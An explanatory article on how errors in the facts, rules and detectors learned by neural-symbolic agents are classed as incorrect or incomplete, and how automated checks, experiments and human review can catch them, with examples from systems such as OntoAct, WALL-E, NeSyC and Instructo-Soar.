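# How to check what a neural-symbolic agent has learned by human review and failure analysis

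## What a neural-symbolic agent learns and how that knowledge can be wrong

A neural-symbolic agent is a computer system that acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated factory or a robot's workspace, and combines neural networks with explicit facts, rules or programs. Neural networks learn patterns from large amounts of data and handle images and ordinary language well, but people find it hard to explain why a network gave a particular output. People can read explicit rules, and computers can draw exact conclusions from them, but rules alone cannot interpret a raw photograph. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes the combination, which it spells "neurosymbolic", as a hybrid that gains the adaptability of networks and the reasoning abilities of symbols.

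Many of these agents also add to their own explicit knowledge. They start with some facts and rules from their designers, derive new ones from experience, and then act on them. Each addition is a learned item, and an agent's knowledge base is all of its explicit items, given and learned. Most learned items are readable, so a person can in principle look at one and see that it is wrong. Items can be wrong in several ways that call for different repairs.

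### Once round the loop

Renkhoff and colleagues review a well-known classification by the computer scientist Henry Kautz, which sorts the ways of combining neural networks and symbols into six types. In one type, a neural network turns images or other raw input into symbols, and a symbolic reasoner then works with those symbols. An agent of this type repeatedly perceives, translates what it perceives into symbols, reasons, acts and learns.

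The middle of the loop is easiest to follow in a system that only answers questions about pictures. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2025) describes such a system. A neural network finds the objects in the picture and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. A second component translates the question into a small program, such as "find the green cubes, then find what stands to the right of them". A symbolic executor runs the program step by step. If the picture contains four objects, the first step yields four numbers between 0 and 1, each giving the probability that a particular object is a green cube. The next step takes those four numbers as input, and the last step produces the answer. The link between the symbol "green cube" and actual green cubes is called the symbol's grounding, and here a neural network supplies it.

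*OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that repairs simulated factories, does household tasks in a text world and plays a survival game. On each turn, the agent converts its observations into symbolic statements, such as that a machine has stopped. A large language model (a neural network trained on text) then proposes an action and, in the factory, an explanation of the fault. A symbolic checker compares the proposal with the stored rules and the current readings, and returns it for revision if it breaks a rule. After the agent acts, its next observation includes the outcome.

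Neural-symbolic agents learn at different times. OntoAct learns before it acts. Its language model reads old maintenance logs or recorded game steps and proposes facts and rules, and those that pass a set of symbolic checks enter the knowledge base. The learned knowledge then stays fixed, and only the agent's representation of the current situation changes. Other agents keep revising their rules as they interact with the environment. People can review a fixed knowledge base once before use, but they have to review a changing one repeatedly. Either kind of agent can keep a trace, which records what it observed, inferred, predicted and did, and the feedback it received.

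### What the agent adds to its knowledge

The simplest thing a neural-symbolic agent learns is a fact about particular objects. In one worked example for OntoAct, the agent reads a handover note and records that storage s1 feeds machine m1.

Some facts concern categories. *The Path to Autonomous Learners* (Abi Akl, 2022) tests a system that extends an ontology, which is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. The system already held that every location is an object and every object an entity, so given the entry that "paris" is an instance of Location, it could infer that Paris is also an object and an entity. Paris also inherited the properties of locations, including latitude, longitude and population count. A wrong entry would have just as many consequences. If the text had been about the Trojan prince, the system would have assigned him a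 population count. The paper itself contains a small error of this sort, which is easy to miss. It calls Paris a "subclass" of Object, although the system's rule only yields "instance". A knowledge base that recorded Paris as a subclass would treat it as a kind of object, of which there could be many examples.

A word sense links a word to one of its meanings. An agent that takes written instructions in a game might record that "table" means a workbench, not a chart. Names inside the knowledge base can also be ambiguous. After Abi Akl loaded a second ontology, the system contained two different concepts called Object, and the new term "square" was connected to both.

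Rules are more general than facts. From a maintenance record, OntoAct can derive a rule that says roughly that if a machine has stopped and the storage that feeds it is empty with no material arriving, then refilling the storage is the repair to try. This rule applies to any storage and machine in the same relation, unlike the fact about s1 and m1, which covers only that pair.

An action description specifies when an action is possible and what it changes. In an example from Mao and colleagues, the action "put-left-of" has the precondition that the agent is holding object x and the postcondition that x is to the left of object y. A neural controller generates the robot's movements in between.

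Finally, an agent can learn neural concept detectors. In Mao and colleagues' framework, the concept "orange" includes a learned vector. To decide whether an object is orange, the system can measure how closely the object's own vector points in the same direction. A reviewer can read the label but not the vector, so they can approve every rule that mentions "orange" without learning anything about which objects the detector picks out.

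### Incorrect and incomplete knowledge

An invented crafting game, simpler than any real one, illustrates the possible faults. The player gathers materials, makes tools near a table, and uses the tools to gather more. Suppose an agent playing this game has learned the following.

| Label | What the agent has | How the invented game works | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | A rule: near a table, with one wood, the agent can make a stone pickaxe | The agent also needs one stone | Incorrect: the rule lacks a condition |
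| K2 | A rule: with a stone pickaxe, the agent can collect iron | The same | None |
| K3 | No rule for placing a furnace | The agent can place a furnace under the right conditions | Incomplete: the rule is missing |
| K4 | A neural detector for iron, which also fires on coal | Iron and coal are different materials | Incorrect: the grounding is wrong |

Let M be the set of true statements about the game that the agent's vocabulary can express and its tasks may call for. A knowledge base K is incorrect if something outside M follows from it, and incomplete if something in M does not. If Cn(K) is the set of everything that follows from K, then K is correct when Cn(K) ⊆ M and complete when M ⊆ Cn(K). A knowledge base can have one of these properties and still be useless, as when it is empty (correct but incomplete) or when every statement follows from it (complete but incorrect).

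The definitions of correctness and completeness come from logic programming, where a program consists of facts and if-then rules. Drabent's *Correctness and completeness of logic programs* (2014) calls a program correct when everything it derives is in a specified set of statements, and complete when it derives all of that set. Learning can be described in similar terms. Shapiro's *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts* (1981) describes learning from examples as a cycle of conjecture and refutation, in which the learner looks for a theory of an unknown set of true statements, M. The learner isn't given a list of the statements in M, so it has to rely on an oracle, which is a person or other source that can say whether a given statement is true.

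Suppose an agent is near a table and has one wood but no stone. K1 implies that the agent can make a stone pickaxe, which is false, so K1 makes the knowledge incorrect. It doesn't make the knowledge incomplete, because K1 still gives the right result in every situation where the agent can make the pickaxe. K3 makes the knowledge incomplete but not incorrect. Without the missing rule, the agent can't work out when it could place a furnace, but nothing false follows from the rule's absence.

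K4 is harder to assess because a detector is not a statement, but we can treat it as the claim that whatever it marks as iron is iron. Suppose it marks a lump of coal as iron. An agent facing the coal with a pickaxe in hand then uses K2 to conclude that it can collect iron there. The conclusion is false, even though K2 is correct. Someone who saw only the failed attempt might well change K2 by mistake, so tracing an error to its source needs separate methods.

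### One slip, two labels

The two labels describe what follows from the knowledge, so they depend partly on how the agent represents that knowledge. K1, which leaves out the stone, is a permission. It lets the agent do something if certain conditions hold. Suppose the agent instead stored prohibitions and treated every action as possible unless a rule forbade it. It might have one rule against making the pickaxe away from a table and another against making it without wood. The same gap in what it learned would now be a missing third rule, against making the pickaxe without stone. "The agent cannot make a stone pickaxe here" is true but would not follow from the rules, so the knowledge would be incomplete. The agent would also conclude that it *can* make the pickaxe, because no rule forbids it, so the knowledge would be incorrect as well.

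Rajamoney and DeJong made much the same point in *The Classification, Detection and Handling of Imperfect Theory Problems* (1987). When a system derives two statements that contradict each other, it may contain a wrong rule, or it may lack a rule that would have defeated one of the two deductions. The repair is to remove the rule in the first case and to find the missing one in the second. They also described a form of incompleteness that produces too many answers instead of none. In their example, a mixture of alcohol and water is heated, and an unknown liquid collects in a second container. The system has no information about which liquid boils first, so it constructs three explanations, in which the unknown liquid is alcohol, water, or a mixture of both. Every step in these explanations looks sound, and the only sign of the missing fact is that the system cannot choose between them.

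Omitting a condition can make a rule too generous or too strict, depending on whether the rule permits or forbids something. A permission that lacks a condition, like K1, is over-general, meaning that it applies in cases where it should not. A prohibition that lacks a condition is over-restrictive, meaning that it forbids too much. In the invented game, for example, the agent cannot collect iron without a stone pickaxe. If the rule omits "collect iron", it forbids the agent from doing anything without a stone pickaxe, including gathering the wood to make one. The rule is then wrong in two ways, because it implies the false statement "the agent cannot gather wood" and no longer implies the true statement "the agent can gather wood".

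Lee and colleagues saw a very similar failure when they rebuilt NeSyC, an earlier agent that learns logical rules and plans with them, and ran it in Mars, a survival and crafting game with altered mechanics. One learned rule required the player to have a tool even when not taking the action that needs it. The game's starting state already broke this rule, so the planner could not produce a plan. Across seven altered worlds, the agent did nothing on 5,325 of its 6,326 turns. Lee and colleagues attribute the failed plans to erroneous or overly restrictive rules, but don't say how many idle turns each kind caused. They also note that their observations concern their own reconstruction of NeSyC.

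Another problem was that the agent revised its rules only after the game rejected one of its commands, and an agent that waits issues few commands that the game could reject. Failed commands tend to reveal an over-general rule like K1, since sooner or later the agent tries to make a pickaxe without stone. But an over-restrictive rule can prevent the attempt that would have shown it to be wrong.

### Verification, validation and success at the task

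Software engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification, as Renkhoff and colleagues define it, checks whether the design and implementation meet the specified requirements. Validation checks whether the system performs as expected and delivers the desired result with sufficient accuracy. For an agent's knowledge, verification means comparing it with a stated specification, and validation means comparing it with the world and with the agent's purpose. The two checks can give different results. If the invented game came with an outdated manual that listed one wood as the only material needed for a stone pickaxe, K1 would pass verification against the manual but fail validation in the game.

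With ordinary software, somebody writes the requirements before the program. A learned item usually has no written requirements, because the agent is learning rules of its environment that nobody has written down. Verification can still show that an item has the proper form or that it doesn't contradict the other items, but determining whether it is true mostly requires validation.

Whether a false consequence counts as an error depends on the program's purpose, because some do no harm. Drabent's example is APPEND, a standard two-rule program for joining lists. One of its rules amounts to "joining the empty list to L gives L", but, like K1, it is missing a condition, since nothing in the program requires L to be a list. The program therefore derives statements about things that are not lists, and strictly speaking it is incorrect as a definition of joining lists. Yet its answers are right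 whenever a programmer uses it to join or split actual lists, and Drabent does not count the discrepancy as an error. He proposes two specifications instead of one: a smaller set of statements that the program must derive, and a larger set that it may derive. It doesn't matter whether the program derives the statements that are only in the larger set.

This is sensible for a program with known uses. An agent that keeps meeting new tasks is a harder case, because a false consequence that is irrelevant today may determine what the agent does next month. For example, K1 is harmless only while the agent carries stone.

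The same reasoning explains why success at a task is weak evidence for the knowledge behind it. Imagine that the crafting agent always picks up stone on its way to the table, that its part of the map has no coal, and that its task is to collect iron. It will succeed every time. K1 is wrong, K3 is missing and K4 confuses two materials, but the agent never enters a situation in which any of this makes a difference. (Failure is ambiguous as well. A player can lose to bad luck with a flawless knowledge base.)

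In the seven altered worlds of Mars, OntoAct had the best average score of the seven agents compared, using the smallest of the model settings tried. It scored 15.92 percent, against 10.64 for the runner-up, on a measure that combines how often an agent reaches each of the game's achievements. Lee and colleagues then checked OntoAct's 781 crafting and placement commands against the game's true material requirements and found that the agent lacked the materials for 363 of them. All 363 were among the 622 commands for actions whose material costs the knowledge base did not explicitly cover. The 159 commands for actions with an explicit cost rule contained no violations. What the agent had learned about costs therefore held up well in use, but much was missing, and neither fact could be inferred from its score.

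Training on outcomes raises the same difficulty for detectors. Mao and colleagues' question-answering system learns its concepts from pictures paired with questions and answers, without labels for the objects in the pictures. After training on a tenth of the data in CLEVR, a standard collection of questions about simple geometric scenes, it answered 98.9 percent of the test questions correctly. This accuracy is only indirect evidence that the system learned the intended concepts, because concepts with unintended meanings can sometimes yield the right answers throughout training, a problem known as a reasoning shortcut.

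## Automated checks before learned knowledge is stored

When a language model proposes new facts and rules from a set of records, some will be wrong, so an agent can test each proposal before adding it to the knowledge base. The agent may run up to six checks on a proposal. Three compare it with the agent's vocabulary, list of records and existing knowledge, which is mostly verification. The other three compare it with recorded experience, which is a first step towards validation. These checks can take little compute. In Lee and colleagues' OntoAct, they are ordinary code and need no further calls to the language model.

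### Form, source and consistency

The check of form and types compares the proposed item with a schema and returns yes or no. The schema, which the designers fix before learning starts, lists the kinds of entity, the relations between them, the attributes the agent can observe and the templates a rule may follow. In OntoAct's factory, "feeds" is a relation between components, so a proposal that a handover note feeds a machine would fail. The entry that made Paris a subclass of Object would also fail if the schema allowed "subclass" only between categories. The check catches malformed rules, invented relation names and arguments of the wrong kind, but not well-formed items that are false.

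Agents that use software tools often have a similar safeguard. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes designs that require a proposed action to match a typed schema before the system executes it. That check screens a single action, whereas a wrong item in the knowledge base can affect every later decision that depends on it.

The source check takes an item and the records that the language model cites for it. The item passes if it cites at least one record and every cited record exists. This catches missing and invented citations, but it doesn't establish that the records support the item, since a model can cite a real record for a claim that came from its prior knowledge. That matters in a game like Mars, whose altered mechanics make ordinary knowledge misleading. Storing the sources also lets a reviewer who doubts an item go straight to the records behind it.

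The consistency check compares the new item with what the agent has stored and reports any conflict. If the knowledge base lists s1 as a storage, OntoAct rejects a later claim that gives s1 an incompatible type. The agent only decides whether to admit the new item, so the earlier claim stays even if it is wrong. *WALL-E* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that learns rules in Minecraft and in a household simulation. It leaves part of the consistency check to the language model, prompting it to find conflicting rules and change or drop them, because rules drawn from a few early records may be inaccurate.

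### Support, counterexamples and replay

A support check determines whether at least one of an item's cited records is an instance of what the item describes. Suppose a maintenance record shows that a machine stopped because its storage was empty, and the model turns this into a rule about replacing broken machines. The rule is well formed and its source exists, but a support check would catch the misreading because the incident doesn't match the rule.

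A counterexample check goes through every recorded case to which the item applies, including those the model didn't cite, and compares the number that contradict the item with a limit. A failure in which C held contradicts a rule of the form "if C holds, the action works", and only such failures can show that the rule is missing a condition. A success in which C did not hold contradicts a rule of the form "the action works only if C holds", and can show that C is unnecessary.

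Replay uses the item to make predictions about transitions that the learner has never seen. A transition records the situation, action and result of one step. Replay then counts the correct and incorrect predictions among the transitions to which the item applies. This can catch rules that fit a coincidence in the learning records. For example, if an agent's only three failures to place a furnace all happened at night, it may learn that furnaces cannot be placed at night. One successful placement at night among the held-back transitions would refute that rule.

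OntoAct, WALL-E and NeSyC all test their candidates on the records they learn from. NeSyC comes closest to replay, because it gives its language model random batches of examples and uses a solver to score the resulting rules on the whole collection. Some of those examples may not have been used to form a particular hypothesis, but all of them are used in learning. Testing on fresh records requires setting some aside before learning begins.

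### OntoAct's admission test

Before it acts, OntoAct works through its corpus of records, D, in batches. From each batch, the language model proposes pairs (x, π), where x is an item and π is the set of records it came from. The first part of the test combines form and source:

β = Typed(x; T) · 1[∅ ≠ π ⊆ D]

Typed(x; T) is 1 if x conforms to the schema T, and 0 otherwise. The bracket is 1 if π contains at least one record and all its records belong to D. The second part multiplies β by the results of the further checks:

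α = β · ∏ 1[c(x, π; K, D)], with one factor for each check c in Cₓ

Here K is the knowledge stored so far, and Cₓ is the set of checks that apply to items of x's type. Each factor is 1 if the item passes that check and 0 if it fails, so a single failure makes the product 0. OntoAct stores the item, together with its sources, only if α = 1. After the last batch, it runs a pass over the assembled knowledge, because some faults only show up there.

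An item must pass every check in the formula, but the designers choose which checks to include. If Cₓ is empty, the product over it is 1 by convention, so the item is stored on the basis of its form and source alone. The significance of a pass therefore depends on the type of item and the environment. Lee and colleagues use three environments: Tacit-FLE, a simulated factory with synthetic maintenance logs; the game Mars; and ALFWorld, a text world of household tasks.

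| Environment | Source | Support | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit-FLE | The program attaches the current document, or the model cites records | For a repair pattern, at least one cited incident must show the same link between symptom and cause | No general count; a final pass removes certain patterns that would confirm themselves |
| Mars | At least one cited transition must concern the item's subject | Rules that block an action need recorded failed attempts | At most one for most rules; a blocking rule also fails if the action ever succeeded under its condition |
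| ALFWorld | Every cited record must concern the action in question | At least one cited success must show all the proposed conditions holding | No recorded success may contradict the conditions |

In the factory, if none of the cited incidents matches a repair pattern, the program returns the pattern to the language model once with an explanation of the mismatch, and discards it if the revision also fails. The final pass checks patterns that attribute a component's symptom to a fault in the same component. For example, if a pattern attributed every stoppage to a fault in the stopped machine, every stoppage would count as support for it. OntoAct removes such a pattern if the logs contain an incident with the same symptom in which a different component was repaired.

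Operating practices in the factory, such as "don't do this under that condition" or "check this before intervening", get much lighter checks. The model draws them from the whole corpus, and they need only a valid form and genuine citations, not the support test that repair patterns must pass. A mistaken prohibition could therefore be stored because it cites a real document. This leniency seems risky, because a prohibition can prevent the attempt that would refute it.

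Tolerating one contradiction in Mars protects a correct rule against a single odd record, but a single record may be the only evidence that a rule is wrong. The ALFWorld check tolerates no contradictions, but it compares the proposed conditions only with successes. These are necessary conditions, such as having to hold an object before putting it down, so a recorded success without the condition refutes it. But if the model leaves out a necessary condition, the remaining conditions are still true of every success, and the proposal passes. The corpus also contains failures, which the model can read when it proposes conditions, but the admission test doesn't use the failures.

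### Compiled rules and scored rules

WALL-E starts from prediction errors. Before each action, a language model predicts whether it will succeed, and the agent compares the prediction with what happened. From the recorded steps, the model writes rules in ordinary language, revises them and translates them into short programs. In this version, Zhou and colleagues run the programs on the recorded steps and discard any rule that gets even one wrong.

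A second filter then selects the most useful rules. It collects the transitions that the language model predicted wrongly without any rules, and looks for a small set of rules that corrects as many of them as possible. At each step, it adds the rule that corrects the most remaining errors. Suppose there are ten errors. Rule A corrects six, rule B corrects five, including four that A also corrects, and rule C corrects the three that neither A nor B does. The filter picks A first and then C, because C corrects three of the remaining errors and B corrects only one. If it can keep only two rules, it drops B.

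This filter also removes every rule that covers only transitions the language model already predicted correctly. It would remove K2, the correct rule that a stone pickaxe lets the agent collect iron, if the model predicted those results unaided. A rule missing from WALL-E's list has therefore not necessarily been refuted. The list also omits knowledge the agent relies on that remains inside the language model, where nobody can read it.

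*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds two graphs, one of which materials an item needs or uses up and one of where things are. It also reports a "cover rate", the share of the language model's wrong predictions that the learned knowledge corrects. In Mars, this rose from 0 to 92.3 percent over successive rounds of learning. That is good evidence that the rules correct errors, but the rate doesn't measure precision. It leaves out predictions that were already right, so a rule could score well while making some of them wrong. The formula for selecting rules in this version also rewards corrected errors without penalizing new ones. The 2024 version guards against this by first discarding every rule that makes a wrong prediction.

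Both versions compare only whether an action succeeds or fails, not the full situation afterwards. Zhou and colleagues reason that the rest mostly follows from the result (if the agent succeeds in making a table, it has one more table and less material), while weather and passing creatures add noise. As a result, the comparison can miss a false belief about how much material an action uses until that belief causes a failure. OntoAct's checks in Mars do compare an item's stated effects with the recorded ones.

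NeSyC gives its rules a score where OntoAct gives each item a pass or a fail. Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *NeSyC*, sort the agent's experience into positive examples, in which an action worked, and negative ones, in which it didn't. A language model proposes rules in the notation of answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a program called a solver finds every situation that a set of rules allows. The solver then tests the proposed rules, H, on both kinds of example:

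score(H) = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of positive examples that the rules allow, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative examples that they wrongly allow. A perfect set of rules scores 1 − 0 = 1. A set that allows everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a set that forbids everything also scores 0 − 0 = 0. The score therefore penalises both over-general and over-restrictive rules, as long as there are both positive and negative examples. Choi and colleagues give more weight to examples from the agent's current environment, so that older examples don't outweigh evidence of new conditions.

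If the rules fall short, NeSyC returns the solver's results to the language model, which revises the rules. After a fixed number of rounds, NeSyC accepts the best set of rules it has found, even if that set still contradicts some of the examples. When an action fails in use, NeSyC adds the failed attempt to the negative examples and resumes learning.

### Twelve successes with stone in the inventory

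K1 is the incorrect rule that an agent can make a stone pickaxe if it is near a table and has one wood. Suppose the crafting agent's records contain twelve attempts to make a stone pickaxe. All twelve succeeded, and each time the agent was near a table and carried both wood and stone. The language model proposes K1 and cites all twelve records.

K1 passes every check. It uses known types and a permitted template, its sources exist, and it conflicts with nothing in the knowledge base. All twelve records support the rule, since each shows the agent making the pickaxe near a table with wood. There is no counterexample because no attempt failed. Replay wouldn't reveal a problem either, because a rule learned from nine of the records would correctly predict success in the other three.

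Twelve successes out of twelve support K1 only for agents that carry stone, which is the part of K1 that was true. A rule that failed in a quarter of the situations it covers would pass twelve randomly chosen ones only about 3 percent of the time (0.75¹² ≈ 0.03). But K1 also covers situations without stone, and the agent recorded none of those, so the calculation doesn't apply to the whole rule.

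K1 gets a NeSyC score of 1 on these records. Its true-positive rate is 1, and there are no negative examples from which to calculate a false-positive rate, so the true-positive rate is the only term left in the score. The correct rule, which also requires stone, scores 1 too, and so does a rule that lets the agent make a stone pickaxe anywhere with no items. Without failures, the learner can't use the score to choose the correct rule over the other two.

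This happened when Lee and colleagues rebuilt NeSyC for their factory. They noted that the maintenance logs contain no examples of failed actions, so the score there reduces to its positive term. The logs record many problems, such as stopped machines and empty storages, but a broken machine is not a failed action. A repair that the plant rejected would count as one. A repair that went ahead but didn't fix the fault wouldn't necessarily count, because Lee and colleagues instruct the learner not to treat an unsuccessful task as an action that the agent couldn't perform.

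If the crafting agent's records also included a failure near a table, with wood but without stone, the effect on K1 would depend on the system. The 2024 version of WALL-E would discard a compiled rule that predicted success here, because the rule would be wrong once. In NeSyC, K1 would allow the only negative example, so its score would fall from 1 to 0 (ignoring the weights), while the correct rule would keep its score of 1. With OntoAct's settings for Mars, K1 would still pass because one contradiction is within the limit, but a second failure would keep it out. With the settings for ALFWorld, K1's conditions would pass regardless of the number of such failures, because that test looks for contradictions only among successes.

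### Choosing an informative experiment

An agent that can act can run an experiment instead of waiting for the missing record to turn up. The experiment is informative if rival rules predict different results. K1 and the correct rule make the same prediction whenever the agent has stone, so a thirteenth pickaxe made with stone would not help to choose between them. If the agent puts its stone away and tries again, K1 predicts success and the correct rule predicts failure.

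The agent first needs to suspect that stone matters. One simple method is to list everything that was present in all the recorded successes but doesn't appear in the rule. Any of these features could be a missing condition. Suppose there are seven: stone, a sapling, a sword, daylight, full health, grass nearby and water nearby. The agent could remove one at a time, which takes seven attempts. If at most one of them matters, it can be quicker. It removes four at once, and a failure means that the needed feature is among those four, while a success clears them all. Halving the possibilities in this way takes three attempts to find the missing condition or to show that there isn't one. (Changes in the inventory can narrow the list beforehand. If a stone disappears whenever the agent makes a pickaxe, stone is the obvious thing to test first.)

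This reasoning assumes that nothing else causes a failure. If a creature can interrupt the agent's work, one failed attempt is weak evidence against a rule, and the agent should repeat the experiment before adding a condition. Otherwise, it may replace a rule that is too general with one that is too restrictive.

NeSyC gets negative examples only from the mistakes it happens to make while pursuing its tasks. For ALFWorld, Lee and colleagues collected failures on purpose. In each of six training games, they made 20 exploratory probes before running an expert policy, and the resulting 238 transitions include both successful and unsuccessful steps. The probes widen the range of recorded situations but don't target any particular doubtful rule.

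In the factory, OntoAct chooses its observations to test a particular hypothesis. In Lee and colleagues' worked example, machine m2 has stopped, and the agent hypothesizes that storage s2, which feeds it, has run out of material. The hypothesis requires both that s2 is empty and that no material is arriving. The agent has observed that s2 is empty but hasn't yet inspected the device that delivers material to it, so the hypothesis remains open. If the inspection showed that the device was idle, it would confirm the hypothesis, and if the device was working, it would refute it. If s2 had contained five plates, the hypothesis would already be false, and the agent wouldn't need to inspect the device to test it.

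A repair can also test a hypothesis about the cause of a fault. If the agent refills s2 and the fault remains, OntoAct treats the hypothesis as refuted. If the factory rejects the command, no refill takes place, so the agent learns nothing about the cause.

These experiments test a hypothesis about the current fault but not the stored rule that suggested it. OntoAct discards its hypotheses after each task but keeps its rules, so it can reject a wrong diagnosis and still start the next task with the rule that led to it. To correct the rule, it would have to use the experiment's result to update the knowledge base, as NeSyC does with its failed actions.

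Experiments also take time and can be dangerous. In the simulated factory, an inspection takes 5 seconds of game time and a replacement takes 15, and each uses one of a limited number of turns. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's interventions in a real plant can carry physical risk. Trying an action to see whether it fails could damage equipment or hurt someone. When there is such a risk, it is safer to ask a person who knows the plant whether the action would work.

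## Human review of learned knowledge

Someone who knows the plant or the game can often settle questions that the records leave open. A player can reject K1, the claim that an agent with one wood and no stone can make a stone pickaxe, without running an experiment. People can review each learned item before the agent stores it, which can stop an error before it does any harm but requires a human decision every time. They can also check a sample of the stored items and estimate how many are wrong. This takes far fewer decisions, but it corrects only the errors in the sample.

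### An agent that asked before it learned

*Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) describes Instructo-Soar, a simulated robot that learns from English instructions. It works in a room with tables, blocks, buttons, a light and an electromagnet. Its knowledge consists of if-then rules in Soar, a general architecture for building agents. Because the robot perceives the room perfectly, its instructor has to correct only its rules and not its groundings, the links between its symbols and what it perceives.

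An instructor teaches a robot to pick up a red block by dictating the steps: go to the yellow table, move the arm above the block, lower it, close the hand and raise the arm. When the instructor says the task is finished, the agent guesses that the goal of "pick up" includes everything that has changed since the command: the robot is at a table, the hand is holding the block, and the hand and block are in the air. The agent shows this list to the instructor, who can remove the condition about the table before confirming the rest. The instructor can also add conditions that matter but didn't change, such as the colours of the blocks when the task is to build a model traffic light.

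In a second example, the instructor tells the robot to push the red button to turn on the light, but the agent has not learned that the button affects the light. It asks whether pushing the button turns on the light. When the instructor says yes, the agent proposes that this happens when the light is off and both the light and the button are on the table. This rule is too general because only the red button works, so the instructor corrects it with a short sentence that adds the colour.

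The confirmed rule probably still has the opposite fault of being too restrictive. It applies only when the light and the button are on the same table, and nothing in Huffman and Laird's description of the room suggests that the table matters. An instructor can easily approve such a condition because it is true of the situation in front of them. To notice the problem, they have to ask whether the button would still work if someone moved it.

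Huffman and Laird made the agent ask for confirmation before storing nearly every guess because it could not recover from incorrect knowledge. For example, if an instructor said never to grasp red blocks and later allowed grasping those with safety signs, the agent could not revise the first rule. In one exception, the agent did not ask when the instructor prohibited grasping green blocks without giving a reason. It guessed that holding a green block was a state to avoid and stored this without confirmation because the guess was so narrow.

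The agent also derived rules from its existing knowledge without submitting them for confirmation. In a test scenario of 100 instructions, it learned roughly 4,700 rules, far more than anyone would willingly confirm. A mistake in one confirmed guess could therefore spread to rules the instructor never saw.

The need for review also depended on what the agent already knew. When Huffman and Laird removed some of its background knowledge, including the fact that closing the hand around a block means holding it, the agent had to guess when each step of "pick up" applied. One guessed rule was too restrictive because it covered only blocks, although the robot could pick up other small objects. It was also too general because it didn't require the block to be small. Only the instructor could correct the rule.

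Huffman and Laird still wanted their agents to stop asking for confirmation of everything. They observed that human students don't ask for so much confirmation, but jump to conclusions and revise them later. The next agents would accept reasonable inferences without asking, except in extreme cases, and a newer version could already correct an over-general rule when an action failed unexpectedly. Correcting rules after failures works better for over-general rules than for over-restrictive ones, which may never cause a failed action. So if an instructor has time for only a few questions, more of them should be about prohibitions than permissions.

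### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer needs more than the item itself. The table shows what a reviewer of K1 could usefully see.

| Shown to the reviewer | In the case of K1 | What it helps the reviewer judge |
|---|---|---|
| The item in formal notation | can_make(stone_pickaxe) if near(table) and wood ≥ 1 | Exactly which conditions the agent will test |
| A paraphrase | Near a table, an agent with at least one wood can make a stone pickaxe, whatever else it carries | Whether the rule is true in general |
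| The source | Twelve successful attempts, with a list of what the agent carried each time | Whether the records support the rule, and what they have in common |
| An example of its use | An agent with one wood and no stone sets out to make a stone pickaxe | Whether the rule gives the right result in a case that the records don't contain |

The choice of example can decide the outcome of the review. A reviewer would learn nothing new from one of the twelve recorded attempts. A program should instead construct an example that leaves out something all the source records share, as an agent would when choosing an informative experiment, and let the reviewer supply the result. For a prohibition, the best example is an action that the rule would prevent.

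The paraphrase is for reviewers who can't read the formal notation. Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues tested this arrangement in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), using action descriptions in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. A language model receives a short description of an action, such as switching on a small appliance, and writes its preconditions and effects, along with an English explanation of each new symbol. After working through all the actions, it repeats the process with the full list of symbols, because a symbol invented for one action can reveal a precondition missing from another. For instance, the model might leave out the possibility that furniture is closed until it has described how to open it.

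A validator, an ordinary program, then finds basic syntax errors. People look for factual errors, such as missing effects. They read an English translation of each action description and comment in English, and the language model revises the PDDL. Guan and colleagues applied the method to two standard planning domains and a household robot. GPT-4 produced descriptions of 41 actions, with more than 400 conditions and effects. Guan and colleagues report that it could correct all the errors when it received feedback, though this can only mean the errors that the validator and reviewers had found. They also report that a planner used the corrected descriptions to solve 48 difficult tasks. People correct the 41 descriptions once instead of inspecting every plan that the agent makes from them, so the method saves more work with each new task.

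The translation can hide an error. In this scheme, the same language model writes the formal description, explains its symbols and translates it into English. Suppose the PDDL requires the robot's hand to be full before it grasps a cup, but the model translates this as "the hand is empty" because that is the more usual condition. The reviewer would approve a sentence that doesn't match the rule. A program that fills in fixed templates produces clumsier English, but it always translates the same rule the same way, and a programmer can check the templates once.

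Some items also have consequences that their wording doesn't reveal. *Hybrid Machine Learning/Knowledge Base Systems Learning through Natural Language Dialogue* (Nirenburg, Krishnaswamy and McShane, 2023) describes language-endowed intelligent agents, which translate sentences into formal meanings using an ontology and a lexicon of about 30,000 word senses. In the paper's example, an agent reads a sentence defining systemic sclerosis as an autoimmune disease of unknown origin that affects connective tissue. Its lexicon contains every word in the sentence except "systemic" and "sclerosis". The agent drafts a separate entry for each, identifies the sentence as a definition, and replaces the drafts with one entry for the whole phrase. It then files the new concept under autoimmune disease.

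The new concept has four properties taken from the sentence and many more inherited from the concepts above it. A reviewer who checks only those four against the sentence also approves the inherited ones, which the sentence doesn't mention. The reviewer should see at least the inherited properties that the agent is likely to use. In this architecture, the builders can switch on human validation of new entries.

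Reviewers who are asked "Is this right?" tend to say yes to anything plausible. It is better to ask separately whether the item is true in every case it covers, whether it contains an unnecessary condition, and whether the source supports it. A true item with an irrelevant source may still be worth storing, but the mismatch is a sign that other items the language model drew from the same records may be wrong. Reviewers also need to be able to answer "I don't know". Without this option, an electrician judging a rule about hydraulics will guess, and the agent will store the guess as a confirmed fact.

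### Accepting, editing or rejecting an item

When a reviewer accepts an item, the agent can store it with the reviewer's name, the date and the version reviewed. These details help later if a change in the plant makes an old rule false or a reviewer turns out to have misunderstood a relation.

An edit creates a new item, so the automated checks have to run again. If a reviewer adds "one rock" to K1 and the agent's vocabulary has only "stone", the check of form will catch the mismatch. If the reviewer adds "two stones" and one of the twelve successful attempts began with a single stone, the counterexample check will catch the mistake. When a language model makes the edit, as in Guan and colleagues' method, the reviewer should also check the revised version before accepting it, since the model may have changed something else.

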